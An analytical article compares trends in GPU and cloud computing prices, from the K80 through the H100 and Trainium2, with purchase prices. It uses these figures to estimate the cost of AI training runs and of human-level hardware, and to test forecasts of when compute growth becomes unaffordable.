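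The kind of arithmetic matters so much because chip designers must divide limited space between different circuits. Neural networks work well with 16-bit numbers, so Nvidia devoted more and more of its chips to 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, circuits that do only multiply-adds. The K80 of 2014 has a peak of 8.7 TFLOPS in single precision and no faster 16-bit mode. The P100 of 2016 reaches 9.3 TFLOPS in single precision and 18.8 in 16-bit, according to TOP500 (2016). AWS gave the corresponding figures for the V100 as 15.7 and 125. Between the K80 and the V100, single-precision speed less than doubled while 16-bit speed rose 14-fold.

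Comparisons of rental prices also depend on the precision used. Amazon advertised P3 instances as up to 14 times faster than its previous GPU instances, apparently comparing the new machines' mixed-precision speed with the old ones' single-precision speed. In single precision, P3 was 1.8 times as fast as P2, and each FLOP cost only 5% less on demand. The Next Platform calculated that the earlier move from G2 to P2 instances cut the price of single-precision computing by about 22% and of double-precision (64-bit) computing by a factor of ten.

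AI Impacts suspected that some of the fast progress in half precision was a one-off, as designers gave half-precision circuits chip space that other circuits had used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objected in 2022 that AI Impacts had fitted the rate for multiply-adds to only nine data points.

Epoch AI's own study that year covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that single-precision speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew tenfold in about 8 years. It found no significant difference between single and half precision, though only 91 of the GPUs had half-precision data. Its single-precision rate is roughly twice as fast as AI Impacts', partly because Epoch AI fitted a line through all the GPUs, while AI Impacts followed only the cheapest. When Epoch AI used only the best-value GPU of each month, tenfold growth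 took nearly 10 years.

More recent work has focused on the chips that AI companies buy. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compiled specifications for 102 GPU models from the mid-2000s to 2025, with launch prices where they could find them. Peak speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in half precision and 31.3% in single precision. Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, but speed rose much faster. Speed per dollar grew more slowly in double precision, by 4.9% a year on chips with few 64-bit circuits.

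Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%) for chips bought from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so the figure reflects purchases rather than product launches. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the data cover only twelve quarters and one big change of generation, 49% is an unreliable guide to the next few years.

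### Rents beside purchase prices

The table lists these trends beside the rental rates. One new row gives a 16-bit rental rate calculated from the V100's on-demand price in October 2017 and the H100's Capacity Block price in March 2025.

| What was priced | Period | Metric | Precision | Fall in price per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rented** | | | | | |
| c4.8xlarge, AI Impacts' readings | 2015–2017 | Geekbench, same speed both times | Double | 22% | 9 years |
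| EC2 processors, C4 to the best | 2015–2025 | SPECint | Whole numbers | 10% | 21 years |
| EC2, P3 to G6e | 2017–2024 | Peak | Single | 20% | 10 years |
| EC2, P3 to Trn2 | 2017–2024 | Peak | Single | 32% | 6 years |
| EC2, V100 to H100 | 2017–2025 | Peak | Half | 22% | 9 years |
| **Bought** | | | | | |
| Computers generally, AI Impacts | About 1990–2015 | Mostly instructions per second | Various | 44% | 4 years |
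| GPUs, AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Peak | Single | 13% to 21% | 10 to 16 years |
| GPUs, AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Passmark score | Not applicable | 17% | 12 years |
| GPUs, AI Impacts | 2011–2020 | Peak | Single | 13% | 17 years |
| GPUs, AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | Peak | Half | 21% | 10 years |
| GPUs, AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | Peak | Half, multiply-adds | 40% | 5 years |
| GPUs, Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | Peak | Single | 25% | 8 years |
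| Nvidia datacentre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Peak | Single | 24% | 8 years |
| Nvidia datacentre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Peak | Half | 29% | 7 years |
| AI chips, Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Peak, weighted by spending | Adjusted for number of bits | 33% | 6 years |

The fairest comparison is between the V100-to-H100 rents and Del Sozzo and colleagues' half-precision trend, since both divide the peak speed of Nvidia's datacentre chips by prices not adjusted for inflation. Rents fell by 22% a year and purchase prices by 29%. The difference is suggestive at best, because the rental rate comes from two data points and two kinds of contract, and the purchase trend starts ten years earlier.

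In single precision, the two EC2 accelerator rates fall on either side of the 24% purchase trend. These matches are rougher because Del Sozzo and colleagues counted a faster but less exact 32-bit mode on Nvidia's newer chips, which raises their rate, and because Trn2 doesn't use Nvidia chips.

AI Impacts' 22% for the c4.8xlarge isn't comparable with any of the purchase trends, because the machine stayed the same. The SPECint and Passmark rows don't measure FLOP, and Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers too short and uneven a period to compare with rental rates spanning seven years or more.

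Even when rents and purchase prices are measured the same way, they can diverge. Cloud companies keep machines for years and don't always buy the newest ones. The Next Platform estimated that AWS had to use each machine for three or four years, and noted that the K80 was nearly two years old when P2 instances appeared. Improvements in the chips on sale can therefore take a long time to reach renters.

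Owners can also change the rent on machines they already have, as Amazon did when it cut three-year P3 rates in 2018 and raised prices in 2026. NVIDIA reported that Google had cut its rents for K80s and P100s by up to 36%, bringing the K80 down to $0.45 an hour. Amazon charged $0.90 an hour per GPU for the same chip in its P2 instances, though that included the rest of the computer. Rent also depends on the terms of the contract. Google Cloud (2018) offered TPUs for 70% less to customers who let it interrupt their work. If the normal rate was still $6.50 an hour, they paid $1.95 for the same hardware.

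The gap can be widest when a cloud company designs its own chips. Epoch AI estimated that in late 2025 Amazon's Trainium2 provided 4.4 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100, counting only what Amazon paid its manufacturing partners for Trainium2. Customers who rented Trainium2 in August 2026 got only about 1.6 times as much per dollar as they would have from renting an H100. Amazon seems to have paid roughly 15% of the price of an H100 for each Trainium2 chip while charging 43% of the rent.

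## How rental prices enter estimates of computing costs

AI Impacts made almost no use of the EC2 prices it had calculated. In its 2017 price table, it marked the cloud figure "Expensive so less relevant; shallow investigation", and it based its headline price on GPUs alone. It also left cloud prices out of its trend and rented chips out of its 2020 GPU study.

Leaving out the c4.8xlarge was reasonable, because nobody looking for cheap arithmetic would rent an ordinary processor. The case for leaving out rented GPUs was weaker, because by late 2017 they cost only about 1.6 times as much as an equivalent server.

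### The price of a brain's worth of computing

AI Impacts used the price of bought hardware to estimate the cost of matching a human brain's computing power. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, started from the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, which converts to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS. At $0.0001 per GFLOPS-hour, that much computing cost $3 an hour. Grace noted that if the estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution should already have happened.

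The same calculation gives very different answers at EC2 prices.

| Price used | Price per GFLOPS-hour | Cost of Moravec's brain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Bought hardware, 2015 | $0.0001 | $3 |
| EC2, 2015, Geekbench speed | $0.012 | $360 |
| EC2, 2015, LINPACK speed | $0.0018 to $0.0022 | $55 to $66 |
| EC2, 2017, Geekbench speed | $0.0064 | $190 |

Grace compared these costs with a person paid $100 an hour. At AI Impacts' own EC2 price for 2015, renting enough computing to match a brain would have cost far more than the person, but at the price implied by the machine's speed on LINPACK, it would have cost less.

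AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* also used the purchase price of hardware, $3 per GFLOPS, but spread it over five years instead of three. It considered estimates of the brain's speed from 10^13.5 to 10²⁵ FLOPS, which gave costs from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. This range is so wide that even a rental price 120 times higher makes little difference to the uncertainty about the cost.

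### Two ways to cost a training run

Rental prices matter more for estimating the cost of training a particular AI model, because many AI companies rent their chips. One method multiplies chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run) by a rental rate. The other adds up the training run's share of the hardware's purchase price, the cost of electricity, and sometimes other running costs.

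Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, applied both methods to models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For the purchase method, they took the price of a chip and added the rest of the server and the network. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as GPUs' speed per dollar improves, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year and 10% after about seven. The hardware charge for each chip-hour is then:

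value at the start of training × 0.14 × ln 10 ÷ 8,760

For new hardware, this means dividing the price by about 27,200 hours, or 3.1 years, which gives almost the same answer as AI Impacts' three-year amortisation. For example, an Nvidia A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020, or roughly $30,600 with its share of the server and network, so each hour of training on it cost about $1.13 before electricity.

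For the rental method, Cottier and colleagues looked for the price of the same chip, around the time of training, at the cloud company the developer had most likely used. They requested quotes from cloud companies and found that customers could often negotiate prices well below the public ones. Although training runs are much shorter than three years, they used three-year rates by default because they judged these to be closest to the negotiated prices.

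Costs were about twice as high on average with rental prices as with purchase prices, similar to the premium of 1.6 to 2 times found earlier for a V100 server and an ordinary processor. But training costs grew at nearly the same rate, 2.4 times a year with purchase prices (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 times a year with rental prices (2.1 to 3.1). This makes sense because a roughly constant markup raises every cost without changing the trend.

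Cottier and colleagues recommended the purchase method for individual models where the data allow it, since the largest developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals. They could check their estimates against reported costs for only two models, and the results conflict:

| Model | Cost based on developers' reports | Rental method | Purchase method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 to $0.9 million |
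| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The BLOOM figure is itself an estimate of the final run's share of the project's grant, based on the energy the run used. Cottier and colleagues thought their purchase-based cost estimates for GPU-trained models could be wrong by a factor of three or four, which is more than the usual gap between the methods.

Buying the hardware outright costs far more than either method's estimate of the training cost. By the purchase method, GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train, but the hardware cost an estimated $800 million to acquire.

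Epoch AI, where Cottier and several of the other researchers worked, has continued to use both methods. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour to estimate the cost of models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Rental prices suit these estimates because MiniMax rents all its research computing and Z.ai rents most of it. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 23% of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 12% of Z.ai's. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

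Epoch AI had used the same range of rents for OpenAI, which owned few chips in 2024. For GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the chips than about the total FLOP, so it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days of use and by the rent. The cost is $130 million if all the low values are used and $1.2 billion if all the high values are used.

Epoch AI's database of models still estimates costs from purchase prices and energy. A chart that Dror Poleg maintains from this database shows the cost of the most expensive known training run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have raised it about 18-fold. However, the database has costs for only some models and may be missing the most expensive ones.

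### A worked example

Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, on chips with a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPS (about the 16-bit speed of an H100) that run at 40% of that peak. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large training runs. The number of chip-hours is:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million

The run costs about $19 million at $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 index of completed H100 rentals reported by EconoTimes, and $24.5 million at the advertised median of $3.53.

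The same run would take the same number of hours on a P3 instance with eight V100s, because that instance also has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in mixed precision.

| Rented machine | Assumed speed | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| c4.8xlarge, three-year rate, October 2017 | Geekbench | $18 billion |
| c4.8xlarge, three-year rate, October 2017 | LINPACK | $2.7 to $3.2 billion |
| P3, on demand, October 2017 | 40% of peak | $170 million |
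| P3, probable three-year rate, October 2017 | 40% of peak | $69 million |
| H100, Amazon Capacity Blocks, August 2026 | 40% of peak | $36 million |
| H100, advertised median, October 2026 | 40% of peak | $24.5 million |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | 40% of peak | $19 million |

In 2017, using AI Impacts' EC2 price to estimate the cost of a large training run would have given a figure at least 100 times too high. The kind of machine chosen made a much larger difference than nine years of falling prices.

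The assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach) affects the estimate about as much as the choice between the two H100 rents. At $2.74 an hour, the run costs $15 million at 50% utilisation, $25 million at 30% and $51 million at 15%. Denain and Wu assumed only 15% to 35% for most training, partly because the Chinese companies used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections.

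Rents can also change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reported that one H100 rental index rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. That increase would have added $4 million to the cost of this run.

### How the rate of decline changes a forecast

Small differences in the assumed rate of decline add up over a decade. The table compares three estimates of how long prices take to fall tenfold: AI Impacts' long-run figure of 4 years, the 9 years calculated from its two EC2 readings, and the 17 years it found for single-precision GPUs. The last column applies each rate to another of Grace's estimates, that a fairly simple brain emulation needing 10¹⁸ FLOPS would have cost $100,000 an hour in 2015.

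| Tenfold time | Fall in cost over ten years | Cost of a $19 million run after ten years | When the emulation would cost $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 316 times | $60,000 | 2027 |
| 9 years | 13 times | $1.5 million | 2042 |
| 17 years | 4 times | $4.9 million | 2066 |

Grace used the four-year rate, which gave 2027. Starting from the 2015 EC2 price instead of the purchase price would delay that date by about 8 years at the four-year rate, or 19 years at the nine-year rate.

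AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) made the rate an explicit part of its calculation:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

Here T is the number of years until hardware matches the brain at the cost of a human worker, H is the FLOPS per dollar this requires, C is the FLOPS per dollar available now, and R is the yearly growth factor. AI Impacts put H at 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰, C at 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ and R at 1.16 to 1.78. Its estimates ranged from 14 years ago to 41 years in the future, with both ends calculated at the slow growth rate of 16% a year. At 78% a year, the upper end would be about 11 years.

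AI Impacts based C on the price of purchased hardware. Using its 2017 EC2 price instead, which corresponds to only about 6 million FLOPS per dollar, would put human-level hardware 44 to 67 years away at the slow rate and 11 to 17 years away at the fast rate. AI Impacts ran the calculation with full probability distributions and gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed and a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040.

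### Two forecasts of when training would become unaffordable

How fast prices fall matters much less when the amount of computing used is growing very quickly. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the growth OpenAI had found, with the computing used in the largest AI experiments doubling every 3.5 months. Carey assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. These figures came from AI Impacts' long-run trend and its more recent GPU data, and Carey used both because progress seemed to have slowed.

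Carey also used a rental price to help set the starting point. At Google's public TPU rate of $6.50 an hour, the final training run of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, would have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, and settled on about $10 million for the whole experiment. A tenth was probably too low. Cottier and colleagues' estimates for the second-generation TPU imply a hardware cost of about $1.50 an hour for the four chips that Google rented out at $6.50, so Google's costs were probably closer to a quarter of the public price.

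Carey concluded that the largest experiment would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, within 5 to 6 years. The calculation slightly overstates how long costs take to grow tenfold. If the amount of computing grows tenfold every 0.97 years, costs should grow tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, not every 1.1 to 1.4, and would reach $200 billion four to six months sooner. Whether the price of computing falls tenfold in 4 years or in 12 changes that date by only about a year.

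Carey's price range has held up well. Rents for EC2's accelerators have fallen at rates that imply a tenfold drop every 6 to 10 years, and Cottier and colleagues used a figure of about 7 years. Computing did not keep growing at the rate Carey had argued was unsustainable. Epoch AI found in 2022 that training compute had been doubling about every six months since deep learning took off.

Lohn and Musser (2022) used cloud prices to address the same question in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They chose cloud prices because rents include buildings, cooling and maintenance, and because most large AI projects had used cloud services. Their main calculation held the price constant at $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), a figure based on the rent and peak speed of a Google TPU. At that price, training the largest model would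 cost more than US GDP by June 2026.

Lohn and Musser had some evidence for a constant price. Amazon had charged the same for its P2 instances from 2017 to 2021, and Google had kept most of its GPU prices unchanged since 2019. The newer A100 offered only 5% more single-precision FLOPS per dollar than the V100. But the price of an old machine like the P2 is a poor guide to the price of the cheapest computing available. The A100 comparison also depends on precision. At the Google rental prices they used, it offered about 2.1 times as many 16-bit FLOPS per dollar as the V100.

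Lohn and Musser also tested other assumptions. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, the date moved from June 2026 to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, the date moved to May 2027. They therefore thought the price trend could delay the date by only a few months.

The assumption that the price would stay constant turned out to be wrong, even after rents rose in 2026. At peak speed, a petaFLOPS-day on an H100 cost about $66 at the October price in an index of completed rentals, and about $126 at Amazon's Capacity Block price in August. The price was $450 in late 2021, so it halved every 1.8 to 2.5 years. This rate is rough because it compares different sellers and types of contract.

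The mistake made little difference to their main conclusion, that the growth in computing would soon have to slow. By the end of June 2026, no training run had cost anywhere near as much as US GDP. Together, Poleg's chart and Cottier and colleagues' figure for GPT-4 suggest that the most expensive run with a published estimate cost about $400 million. Total spending on computing is much higher. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend about twice as much in a year as the $20 billion that Carey thought a private company could spend on a single experiment, although Anthropic's figure covers all its computing, including serving customers.

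Lohn and Musser also warned that the price of computing might rise if demand outgrew the supply of chips. H100 rental prices rose in 2026, four years after the chip's release.
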